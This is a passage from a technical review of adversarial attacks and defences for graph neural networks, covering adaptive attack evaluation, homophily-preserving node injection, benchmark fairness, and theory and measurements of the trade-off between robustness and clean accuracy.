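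Two of the attacks do not depend on a substitute in the same way. To attack a single node, Mujkanovic and colleagues tried every possible edge change at the node and its direct neighbours, kept the most harmful one, and repeated the search. This method needs no gradients, adapts automatically to any defence, and was usually the strongest attack on single nodes. For poisoning, they also computed gradients through training to account for how the weights change when the graph is altered.

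### How much of the claimed robustness remained

The experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each. Many defences performed poorly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned them to be more robust at the same clean accuracy. They tuned the undefended GCN the same way, which makes it a stronger baseline than the one in most papers that propose a defence.

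To compare defences without choosing a single budget, they plotted accuracy $c(b)$ under the strongest attack at each budget $b$ and measured the area above the accuracy $a$ of a network that ignores edges:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db.$$

The integral stops at the budget $b_0$ where the curve reaches $a$, because beyond that point discarding the graph would be better. For attacks on single nodes, they used the ordinary area under the curve.

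On average, the area was 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under attacks transferred from a GCN. For example, a network without edges might score 60%, while a transferred attack steadily lowers a defence's accuracy from 80% on the clean graph to 60% at a budget of 10%. If an adaptive attack steadily lowers it to 60% at a budget of 6%, the area is 40% smaller. At a budget of 5%, accuracy would then be 63% instead of 70%, a loss of 7 percentage points rather than 40.

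Nearly half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN when the attacker targeted the whole test set, and most of the others did about as well as it. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers report. Geisler and colleagues had already tested the Soft Median with gradient attacks computed against it, but the new attacks lowered its estimated robustness further, which shows that an adaptive test can still be too weak.

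Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median. GNNGuard and the Soft Median screen out false neighbours but cannot restore genuine ones that the attacker has removed, so deleting edges is a natural way to attack them. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the most damaging attack on a network was the one built for it. But attacks built for ProGNN also transferred well to other defences, and Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new methods. Passing this test is weak evidence of robustness, because SVD-GCN would have partly passed it without the graphs made specifically for SVD-GCN.

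They left out adversarial training for three reasons. First, it needs the clean graph, but after a poisoning attack the defender has only the altered one, and training on further changes to it might reinforce the attack. Second, an adaptive poisoning attack would have to compute gradients through a training process that contains many attacks, which takes a lot of computation. Third, they considered adversarial training against edge changes an unsolved problem and attributed its reported gains to other techniques, such as self-training.

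The first two reasons apply only to poisoning. In an evasion attack, an adversarially trained GCN or GPRGNN is an ordinary differentiable network with fixed weights, and Gosch and colleagues attacked such networks directly. Their results support the third reason for GCNs but not for the more flexible GPRGNN. The poor results of the seven defences are therefore not evidence against adversarial training in general.

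### Injected nodes that resemble their targets

Tests with injected nodes can mislead in the same way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that attacks built for a plain GCN produce nodes that a defence can easily recognise.

An attacker can reproduce the effect of a false edge by injecting a node. Instead of linking the target directly to an existing node, the attacker puts a new node between them and gives it features that have the same effect on the target. The attacker can then make those features more harmful. For a GCN without its non-linearity, Chen and colleagues prove that the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best attack on existing edges, with an equal or smaller budget.

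Features that count against the target's class tend to differ from the target's own. Suppose the target has features (2, 1), and the classifier subtracts the second feature from the first and assigns the correct class if the result is positive. The attacker starts with a copy of a real node from the other class and repeatedly moves the copy's features in the most harmful direction.

| Injected features | Contribution to the score | Cosine similarity to the target |
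|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −1 | 0.80 |
| (0, 3) | −3 | 0.45 |
| (−1, 4) | −5 | 0.22 |
| (−2, 5) | −7 | 0.08 |

The last version is the best of the four against an undefended network. But a defence that deletes edges with a similarity below 0.1 removes it, so it contributes nothing. The attacker would have done better to stop at (−1, 4).

Chen and colleagues build this restraint into the attack. They define the homophily $h_u$ of node $u$ as the cosine similarity between its features and the degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' features. The attacker then maximises

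$$L\big(f(G')\big)+\frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{inj}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{inj}}}h_u,$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $V_{\text{inj}}$ is the set of injected nodes. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new nodes more similar to their targets. The attacker still doesn't know the defended network and computes the attack on a three-layer GCN, so this is a transfer attack with one assumption about defences built in.

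The experiments covered 38 models, including ordinary and defended networks, on six graphs. Training and testing followed GRB. The table gives the best accuracy of any model in each class. Pruning models include GNNGuard and its faster variants, and the next class has models with layer normalisation or FLAG. Each cell shows accuracy without an attack, under TDGIA, and under TDGIA with the homophily term. Computers is a network of products that Amazon customers buy together.

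| Graph | Best pruning model | Best model with layer normalisation or FLAG | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.74 / 83.44 / 56.95 | 87.29 / 85.72 / 79.45 | 61.75 |
| Citeseer | 74.85 / 74.76 / 60.91 | 75.87 / 75.26 / 72.51 | 65.55 |
| Computers | 93.17 / 88.32 / 74.77 | 93.32 / 91.40 / 90.42 | 84.14 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.77 / 64.49 / 49.36 | 71.40 / 70.97 / 63.57 | 52.49 |
| ogbn-arxiv, targeted | 69.41 / 63.66 / 42.56 | 72.09 / 71.06 / 42.53 | 52.49 |
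| grb-aminer, targeted | 62.78 / 51.34 / 25.78 | 66.97 / 54.82 / 29.94 | 32.80 |

Pruning almost completely stops the original attack on Cora and Citeseer. Adding the homophily term to the attack lowers the best pruning model's accuracy below that of the network without edges in every row. On Cora, the attack with this term lowers that model's accuracy by 26 points more than the original attack does, although the attacker knows nothing about that particular model.

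Models with layer normalisation or FLAG are much more robust when the attacker targets all test nodes, losing 3 to 8 points from their clean accuracy. Targeted attacks on the larger graphs remove this advantage. On ogbn-arxiv, the best such model falls from 72.09% to 42.53%, about the same accuracy as the best pruning model. Other versions of the attack reduce accuracy further in some of the remaining cases, and the lowest accuracy for these models on Cora is 75.25%.

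The results show no sign of a loss in clean accuracy for this class, whose best clean result is higher than that of the pruning models on every row. However, the best model on the clean graph may not be the best under attack. Taking the best result in each case also favours the defender, who would have to choose a model without knowing which attack was coming. The class results do not separate the effects of layer normalisation, FLAG and the underlying network.

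Some of the apparent protection may also come from the choice of surrogate. Chen and colleagues note that attacks developed on linearised networks adapt poorly to networks with normalisation. An attacker might do considerably better with a normalised surrogate, and better still by computing gradients through the defended network.

Keeping injected nodes similar to their targets makes them less harmful to undefended networks. Adding the homophily term to TDGIA lowered average accuracy across all models on Cora only from 66.86% to 65.22%. The average fell much further in the targeted test on grb-aminer, from 32.37% to 22.32%. An attacker would benefit most from the term when they have good reason to expect pruning.

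### A benchmark with an uninformed attacker

Ngo and colleagues focus on making comparisons fair rather than on attacks designed against a particular defence. Their May 2026 benchmark assumes that neither attacker nor defender knows the other's method. They trained models more than 453,000 times, using about 78% of those runs to choose hyperparameters. They tested seven attacks, including a simple baseline of their own.

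The choice of target nodes is one source of unfairness. Many papers follow Nettack and attack 40 nodes: the ten that the network classifies correctly most confidently, the ten it barely gets right, and 20 chosen at random. In sparse graphs, this selection leaves out most high-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues use 50 targets, including the ten with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. For a GCN on Pubmed with one changed edge, choosing high-degree targets lowered the average misclassification rate by 22.59%.

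The tuning of the attacked network also affects how successful an attack appears, and can change how attacks rank. Papers often use one fixed configuration, while a real user would choose the one that performs best on validation data. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned networks were generally easier to attack. For SGA, an attack that searches only a small subgraph around the target, the misclassification rate on a poisoned GIN differed by 15.27% on average between the tuned and fixed versions. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes had the opposite effect, as with GraphSAGE, which became harder to attack.

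The ranking of attacks also depends on the graph and the surrogate model. Against undefended networks, Nettack had an average rank of 1.64 out of seven on homophilic graphs but 5.48 on heterophilic ones. PR-BCD, which used a GCN as its surrogate, beat Nettack in 10 of 15 tests on GCNs but was much weaker against other architectures.

The simple baseline, L¹D-RND, selects nodes by degree and features and changes edges to them, without using gradients or a surrogate model. It took 0.17 seconds to attack 50 nodes on Cora with one change each, compared with about 20 seconds for Nettack. It was usually the weakest attack against undefended models on homophilic graphs, but against defended models it was the best attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND on homophilic graphs, it won 26 of 30 comparisons.

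Ngo and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the progress of published attacks, but it also casts doubt on the robustness figures for the defences. When a nearly random attack does as much damage as an optimised one, the optimised attack is probably targeting the wrong edges. On Cora, a single change by PR-BCD flipped 32.13% of a GCN's targets in the evasion setting, while the nearly random baseline flipped 13.20%. Against GNNGuard the figures were 8.13% and 6.27%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Some of GNNGuard's protection is real, since the baseline also flipped fewer targets, but PR-BCD lost nearly all of its advantage over the baseline.

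GNNGuard was the most robust defence on the homophilic graphs. Attacks flipped 5.46% of its targets on average with one change and 17.61% with five, compared with 27.78% and 52.21% for undefended networks. RobustGCN did no better than the undefended networks, at 28.76% and 55.57%.

On Chameleon, GNNGuard had no flipped targets at any budget because it had deleted every edge in the graph. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model already classifies correctly, so a model that ignores edges never has a flipped target, however many nodes it misclassifies on the clean graph. For the same reason, RUNG's low rates of flipped targets on heterophilic evasion tests, mostly around 2%, are hard to interpret without its clean accuracy.

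The benchmark's tests are transductive, so a network could resist evasion attacks by memorising the clean graph. The benchmark covers attacks on individual nodes, and a defence may behave differently when an attacker must spread a budget over the whole test set. Neither Ngo and colleagues nor Mujkanovic and colleagues include adversarial training against edge changes.

They exclude attacks tailored to each defence, but they did run PR-BCD directly against defended models and found only marginal differences from the transferred version. This does not necessarily contradict Mujkanovic and colleagues, who found that an attack aimed at the defended network can remain weak until the attacker deals with thresholds, unstable gradients and the attack's own settings. An attack designed for GNNGuard could still be much stronger than either version of PR-BCD.

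### Which attacker to test against

An uninformed attacker is arguably more realistic than an informed one. A fraudster who opens accounts on a payment network will rarely have the trained weights, the full graph and the details of the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that transfer attacks matter for security because a real adversary is unlikely to know everything. Attackers are also limited by computing power. Most of the attacks that Ngo and colleagues tested could not finish on ogbn-arxiv, and an attack that can't run at the size of a real network poses little immediate danger to it.

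Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that defences should be tested against attackers who know how they work. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so a stronger attack gives a better estimate. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also be less vulnerable to one who knows less. They also cite image classification, where researchers bypassed ten methods of detecting attacks and later broke seven of nine defences that had appeared robust because they obscured their gradients. They believe that anyone proposing a defence should first make a reasonable effort to break it.

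Both kinds of test are useful, but for different purposes. An uninformed attack estimates the damage existing methods would do if attackers didn't change their behaviour. Someone choosing between two models for immediate use may want that estimate, reported with clean accuracy. It cannot support a claim that a defence is robust, because the defence gives attackers a reason to change.

The homophily-preserving attack makes it harder to justify assuming that attackers know nothing about the defence. Designing it required no access to the defended models, only the knowledge that defences often delete edges between dissimilar nodes. This is in the published literature, so a realistic attacker may know it without knowing any of the model's weights. A benchmark of practical risk should therefore include attackers who know the common defences but not the particular model. For pruning defences, that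 change alone can increase the accuracy loss from two points to nearly thirty.

Researchers also disagree about what an informed attacker should be allowed to do. Chen and colleagues want attacks to preserve homophily, because attacks that don't may produce implausible graphs, such as a citation network in which medical papers cite many linguistics papers. Mujkanovic and colleagues limit only the number of changed edges, and regard a further restriction on the degree distribution as similar to adding a weak defence. Requiring attacks to preserve homophily could have the same effect. If a system checks for dissimilar neighbours, that check should be part of the defence under test, and the attacker should have to get past it. If the system has no such check, the requirement will make an undefended network look safer than it is.

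## Why robustness might cost clean accuracy, and why it might not

The defences described so far make a network depend less on whatever an attacker can change. If edges and neighbours also help to classify nodes on a clean graph, some loss of clean accuracy seems unavoidable. There are proofs that accuracy and robustness are incompatible under some assumptions about the data and the attacker, and compatible under others.

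### Useful but fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which the most accurate classifier is not robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

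A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all $d$ has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. With $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, this mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is right 95% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$. With $d=10{,}000$ this is 0.06, which is small compared with $x_1=\pm1$. Subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of $x_1$, so the classifier that uses only $x_1$ still has 95% accuracy.

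Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes this. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

In 5% of clean cases, $x_1$ has the wrong sign. A classifier with a 1% error rate gets at most a fifth of these cases wrong, so when $x_1$ conflicts with the weak features, it follows $x_1$ at most a fifth of the time. After the attack, every case with a correct $x_1$ looks like one of these conflicts. The classifier still follows $x_1$ in at most a fifth of them, so it gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of all cases right this way. It could be right in some of the remaining 5% only by also making errors on ordinary clean cases, and those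 errors count towards its 1%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the distribution itself.

The theorem requires three conditions: the robust feature is imperfect, the fragile features add information to it, and the attacker is strong enough to reverse them. Without the third, the conflict can disappear. If $\eta$ is $6/\sqrt d$ and the attacker may change each feature by only $\eta/2$, the average of the fragile features is still three standard deviations on the correct side after the attack, and a classifier that uses it keeps 99.9% accuracy. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) shows that in the same problem, preventing the attacker from changing even a fairly small number of features improves the trade-off.

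### The same conflict on a two-class graph

An attacker who changes edges does not change a node's own features, so those features correspond to $x_1$. The node's neighbours correspond to the weak features, since they are informative and the attacker can change them.

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) use a stochastic block model, a random graph in which two nodes of the same class are more likely to share an edge than two nodes of different classes. Their graphs have 1,000 nodes, and they chose edge probabilities of 0.63% within a class and 0.15% between classes to match Cora. A node then has, on average, about three neighbours of its own class and slightly less than one of the other.

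Suppose each node has one feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. Take a positive node with three positive neighbours and one negative neighbour. A classifier multiplies the node's own feature by $w$, adds the neighbours' features, and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. The total has mean $w+2$ and variance $w^2+4$. Each false edge to a randomly chosen negative node lowers the mean by 1 and raises the variance by 1, so after $k$ false edges the accuracy is

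$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w+2-k}{\sqrt{w^2+4+k}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Classifier | Clean (%) | 1 false edge | 2 false edges | 3 false edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average ($w=1$) | 91.0 | 79.3 | 64.7 | 50.0 |
| Own feature counts double ($w=2$) | 92.1 | 84.1 | 73.6 | 61.8 |
| Own feature counts five times ($w=5$) | 90.3 | 86.3 | 81.5 | 76.0 |
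| Own feature only | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Moving from the plain average to $w=2$ improves accuracy in every column, including on the clean graph, because the plain average was a poor classifier. But $w=2$ gives the highest clean accuracy possible for a weighted sum of this kind, so gaining more robustness by raising $w$ further lowers clean accuracy. Raising $w$ to 5 lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on the clean graph and raises it by 7.9 points under two false edges. Ignoring the neighbours lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and is the best choice only if the attacker can add at least two edges.

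These figures are for a careless attacker. An attacker who picks a negative node with a feature of −3 needs only a single edge to cut the accuracy of the plain average to 50% and that of the $w=5$ classifier to 77%.

### When the budget is as large as the neighbourhood

With a large enough budget, the conflict no longer depends on the details of the classifier. Suppose the attacker may change as many edges at a node as the node has neighbours. One option is to delete them all. A classifier whose prediction never changes under attack must therefore give the node the same class as an isolated node with the same features. Since this holds whatever neighbours the node had, the classifier cannot use the edges at all, and its clean accuracy cannot exceed what the features alone allow. (In a transductive test, a classifier could escape by memorising the clean graph.)

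Gosch and colleagues' block model shows how much this can reduce accuracy. They vary $K$, the distance between the two class means in standard deviations, and compute the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, which picks the most likely class given the true probabilities and the labels of the existing nodes. Each of the last three columns gives the share of nodes whose most likely class changes when the attacker links them to the stated number of nodes of the other class.

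| $K$ | Features only (%) | Features and edges (%) | Changed by 1 edge (%) | By 3 edges (%) | By degree + 2 edges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 9.1 |

Complete robustness against an attacker who can isolate nodes reduces clean accuracy by at least 23 points at $K=1$ and by half a point at $K=5$.

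A short calculation explains the last three columns. Each edge to a positive node multiplies the odds of the positive class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2, and each edge to a negative node divides them by 4.2. The missing edges nearly cancel out when the classes are the same size. Three positive neighbours and one negative neighbour give odds of 4.2², or about 18 to 1. At $K=1$, a typical feature vector raises the odds to 29 to 1. Three false edges divide them by 74, which makes the negative class more likely. At $K=5$, the features are so informative that it takes eleven false edges to make the negative class more likely.

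### Over-robustness

If false edges have made the other class more likely, a classifier that keeps its original prediction may be wrong. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. They compare a classifier $f$ with a reference classifier $g$, which in the block model is the Bayes classifier, and consider only nodes where the two agree on the clean graph. An altered graph is an adversarial example if only $f$ changes its prediction, and an over-robust example if only $g$ does.

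Over-robustness is the share of a classifier's apparent robustness that lies beyond the point where $g$ changes. If a network withstands four false edges at a node, but the most likely class changes with the third, only the first two count as useful robustness, so over-robustness is 50%. With a budget equal to each node's degree and $K=0.5$, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness under a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Under Nettack, the figure was 11.4%.

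A GCN classifies a node using its neighbours' features but not their labels. A negative neighbour whose features look positive therefore counts in favour of the positive class, although the Bayes classifier, which uses the label, counts it against. Gosch and colleagues reduced the problem with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and combines them with the network's predictions. This lowered the GCN's share from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy.

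Real graphs provide less evidence, since the true probabilities are unknown there. On Cora-ML, a GCN's prediction for the median node with a single neighbour survived more than ten false edges under a similar weak attack. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that much of this is over-robustness. One well-chosen edge at another node can still make the same GCN fail, so a network can be over-robust at some nodes and not robust enough at others.

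If a model's prediction for a node stays the same after an attacker changes the node's links, whether that is an error depends on what the label means. In the block model, the edges are generated from the labels, so changing the edges alters the evidence for a label but not the label itself. Similarly, a fraudster with faked links to honest customers is still a fraudster. But if the label describes membership of a community, replacing all of a node's links may change its label.

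If false edges make a positive node look like an ordinary negative one, a classifier that uses only features and edges must assign both to the same class. Resisting the attack on the positive node therefore means misclassifying the negative one, which lowers clean accuracy. The size of the loss depends on how common such negative nodes are, and therefore on the attack budget. The per-node limit in LR-BCD, the attack from Gosch and colleagues' paper on adversarial training, allows only two changes at a node with four neighbours. In the example at $K=1$, changing the most likely class would take three, although one changed edge could be enough at a node with an evenly split neighbourhood.

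Gosch and colleagues also prove that there is no trade-off when a classifier labels one newly added node in a fully labelled graph. They minimise the ordinary error plus a weighted penalty for adversarial and over-robust examples. The Bayes classifier has the lowest ordinary error by definition, and it has no adversarial or over-robust examples because both are defined relative to it. It therefore minimises the total whatever the weights.

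This proof is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' result. In their problem, an attack of size $2\eta$ changes the most likely label in nearly every case, so by Gosch and colleagues' definition a classifier that changes its prediction has not failed. The proof removes the trade-off by changing what counts as robustness, but the operator of a fraud detector would still count each fooled prediction as a loss. The proof also requires a model that can represent the Bayes classifier, which uses the neighbours' labels, but ordinary graph neural networks do not take those labels as input.

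### Splitting the adversarial loss in two

Lee and Park locate the conflict in the training objective. They call a node affected if the attacker changed something close enough to influence its prediction, which for a two-layer GCN means within two links. Let $V_a$ be the affected nodes, $V_u$ the unaffected ones, and $\lambda$ the share of nodes that are unaffected. Their theorem states that the adversarial loss equals

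$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{v\in V_u}\big[L(f_\theta(G)_v,y_v)\big]+(1-\lambda)\max_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G,\varepsilon)}\mathbb{E}_{v\in V_a}\big[L(f_\theta(G')_v,y_v)\big].$$

The first part is called the accuracy term and the second the robustness term. The proof splits the sum over nodes into two groups: nodes affected by the attack and nodes whose loss it does not change.

The formula treats the two groups as fixed, but they depend on which edges the attacker changes. The formula holds if $V_a$ and $V_u$ are the groups for the worst graph $G'$, or if the attacker may choose only among graphs that affect the same nodes.

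Even with that repair, the theorem does not prove a conflict. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.2 on the unaffected nodes and 0.3 on the affected ones, and every other network is worse on both. The first network is then the best choice for every $\lambda$. A trade-off arises only if some other network is better on one group and worse on the other, for example with losses of 0.1 and 0.6. That network would be the better choice only when $\lambda$ is above 0.75. Whether such a pair exists depends on the graph and the architecture, and the decomposition does not account for either.

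The name "accuracy term" is also misleading, because clean accuracy covers all nodes and this term covers only those that the attack did not reach. A large budget may leave hardly any such nodes. Lee and Park train with $\varepsilon=0.2$, which allows about 1,000 changed edges on a graph the size of Cora. Each change affects at least the edge's two endpoints and their neighbours, roughly ten nodes in all, so if the changes fell at random, only about one node in 40 would remain unaffected. A GPRGNN passes messages over ten links, so a few changes can affect most of a connected graph, and $\lambda$ is close to zero. If clean accuracy depended mainly on the first term, adversarial training should ruin it, yet the GPRGNN lost only 1.6 points in Lee and Park's test on Cora. Evidently, a network trained on altered neighbourhoods also learns a good deal about clean ones.

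Lee and Park make an additional argument, in prose, that does imply a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. Large budgets can change a neighbourhood so much that it no longer has a meaningful relation to the node's label, and training on the changed neighbourhood then harms the network. This is the same problem as over-robustness, so it applies when the budget is large compared with the node's degree.

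One proposed remedy is to pursue clean accuracy and robustness separately. An ordinary classifier trains on the clean graph, while a second network, the purifier, learns to restore graphs with randomly added and deleted edges. At test time, the classifier receives the purifier's output. But the two networks together are still a single function from graphs to classes. If an attacked positive node and a genuine negative node look the same, the purifier must treat them the same way, so the combination misclassifies one of them. Separation can make training easier, but it doesn't remove this limit. On Cora, the purifier lost less than a percentage point of clean accuracy and added far more robustness than adversarial training did. This suggests that the adversarially trained networks were well short of the best available trade-off.

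### Adversarial noise as regularisation

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy, as FLAG did on several large graphs. Tsipras and colleagues found that networks trained adversarially on small samples of MNIST were more accurate on unaltered test images than networks trained normally. As the training set grew, the advantage shrank and then became a disadvantage. The benefit with small training sets was weaker on two datasets of natural images.

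A linear classifier shows how both effects can come from the same mechanism. Suppose it has two classes and trains on 140 papers, the number of labels in Cora's usual split, with features that record which words occur. A paper's margin is the score in favour of its correct class. If an attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst change lowers each paper's margin by $\varepsilon\sum_k|w_k|$. A weight $w$ on a word that occurs in only one paper raises that paper's margin by $w$ but lowers the margins of all 140 papers by $\varepsilon w$, which is a total loss of $1.4w$ when $\varepsilon=0.01$. At the start of training, when all papers count equally, the classifier therefore leaves this word's weight at zero. That is sensible, because the link between a class and a word that occurs only once is probably a coincidence.

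With 14,000 labelled papers, a word that occurs in 100 of them, all from the same class, is reliable evidence. A weight $w$ on that word raises the total margin by $100w$ but lowers it by $140w$, so training discards the word too. The perturbation size that removed noise from the small dataset therefore removes useful information here.

This argument applies to graphs with few labels and attackers who make small changes to features. It fits Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, where a model has to learn weights for hundreds or thousands of words from 20 labels per class. It less obviously explains FLAG's gain on ogbn-products, where about 190,000 nodes have training labels.

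The gains from regularisation are also consistent with the proof about fragile features, because Tsipras and colleagues compare the best possible classifiers, while FLAG improved on networks that were overfitting. In the block-model table, moving from $w=1$ to $w=2$ likewise raised both accuracies because the starting point was poor.

### Classes that are far apart

The strongest argument that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy comes from image classification. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They prove that for any such dataset, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker may move each example by up to $r$.

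The classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearest possible example. An unaltered example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. Moving it by $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so it stays within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other.

Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, every test image was at least 0.220 from all training images of other classes. Attackers in typical experiments may change each pixel by up to 0.031. The distances on the other three datasets were also more than twice the usual limit, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. The classes in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed are not separated, because they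 follow normal distributions, which have no limits and therefore overlap.

The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for separated data, but not that anyone can find it from a training set. Widely spaced images would count as separated even if their labels were random, and no method could learn to predict random labels. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%, and accuracy under attack was only 43.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the training methods, which fit the training images much better than the test images. Results with dropout support their explanation. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adding dropout raised the clean accuracy of one robust training method from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

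Separation means little for attacks on edges. These attacks cannot alter features, so nodes with different features remain different however many edges change. Almost every graph whose nodes have distinct features is therefore separated for every budget, and the classifier proved to exist could be a list of feature vectors with their labels. It would ignore the edges and be useless on new nodes. The important quantity is how well a classifier can predict the labels of new nodes from features alone. In the block model, this accuracy ranged from 59.0% at $K=0.5$ to 99.3% at $K=5$.

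The argument carries over better to small changes in features. Two different lists of zeros and ones differ by 1 in at least one entry, so they are separated with $r=0.5$, fifty times the perturbations of 0.01 that Feng and colleagues used to test their networks. The distance shrinks if preprocessing rescales the lists. With this separation, a network could be robust without losing accuracy, and GCORN, the GCN with nearly orthonormal weights, seems to achieve some of that robustness. On the three graph classification datasets where GCORN's clean accuracy barely differed from a GCN's, Abbahaddou and colleagues found that GCORN raised accuracy under a PGD attack on the features from 56.7% to 65.4% on PROTEINS, from 61.8% to 68.6% on D&D and from 54.9% to 62.4% on NCI1.

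## The measured cost in clean accuracy

The clean accuracy lost to a defence is easiest to judge when one team tests several defences on the same data, against the same attacks and with an undefended control for each. Lee and Park did this on Cora, using inductive tests, adaptive attacks and self-trained controls.

### Several defences on one graph

The table gives accuracies on the clean graph and under PR-BCD attacks at three budgets. Adversarial training used PR-BCD with a budget of $\varepsilon=0.2$, and every adversarially trained network was also self-trained.

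| Network | Clean | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN, self-training | 81.1 | 65.5 | 51.8 | 36.8 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
| GCN, self-training | 82.5 | 65.0 | 52.7 | 37.2 |
| GCN, adversarial training | 80.3 | 64.0 | 51.7 | 34.6 |
| APPNP, self-training | 82.3 | 68.2 | 54.7 | 37.7 |
| APPNP, adversarial training | 81.2 | 67.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
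| GAT, self-training | 79.4 | 53.0 | 36.5 | 24.8 |
| GAT, adversarial training | 78.8 | 62.1 | 51.2 | 39.0 |
| GCN, ordinary training | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 |

At $\varepsilon=0.25$, adversarial training lowers the GPRGNN's clean accuracy by 1.6 points and raises its accuracy under attack by 9.3 points. The GCN loses clean accuracy and gains nothing under attack. APPNP, which has a fixed filter like the GCN, loses 1.1 points and gains 0.6. The GAT gains the most, 14.7 points for a clean loss of 0.6, but it starts so low that its accuracy under attack is still below that of a GCN without adversarial training.

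The result for the GCN depends on the attacker. When Lee and Park trained it against LR-BCD, which limits the changes around each node, its clean accuracy was 80.5%, 2.0 points below that of the self-trained GCN. Its accuracy under LR-BCD was 62.8% at $\varepsilon=0.25$ and 52.6% at $\varepsilon=0.5$, which was 2.1 and 4.2 points higher than the self-trained model's 60.7% and 48.4%.

The Soft Median's clean accuracy is 2.0 points lower than an ordinary GCN's, and its accuracy under attack at $\varepsilon=0.25$ is 13.1 points higher. Without any self-training, it comes within about a point of the adversarially trained GPRGNN. Its accuracy under attack may be overstated, because Lee and Park tuned the attack's loss function and block size on that model, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues had to adjust their attack specifically for the Soft Median.

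EvenNet, another network in the comparison, ignores neighbours that are an odd number of links away. Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training pushes a GPRGNN's odd coefficients close to zero, so EvenNet has part of that pattern built in. EvenNet and an ordinary GPRGNN both have 81.4% clean accuracy, and at $\varepsilon=0.25$ they have 51.7% and 49.4% respectively. Removing the odd steps therefore does not lower clean accuracy, but it adds only 2.3 points under attack. Adversarial training also puts more weight on a node's own features, which probably matters more.

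### Which differences exceed the noise

Most of these losses in clean accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs. For example, Lee and Park report 81.1 ± 1.8 for the self-trained GPRGNN and 79.5 ± 2.0 for the adversarially trained one. Their table does not give the number of runs, but they mostly follow the set-up of Gosch and colleagues, who used three splits. If Lee and Park also used three independent runs, and the spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$ are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two means is $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/3}$.

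| Comparison | Clean change | Standard error | Change at $\varepsilon=0.25$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN, adversarial training against self-training | −1.6 | 1.6 | +9.3 | 2.6 |
| GCN, adversarial training against self-training | −2.2 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Soft Median against ordinary GCN | −2.0 | 1.1 | +13.1 | 1.2 |

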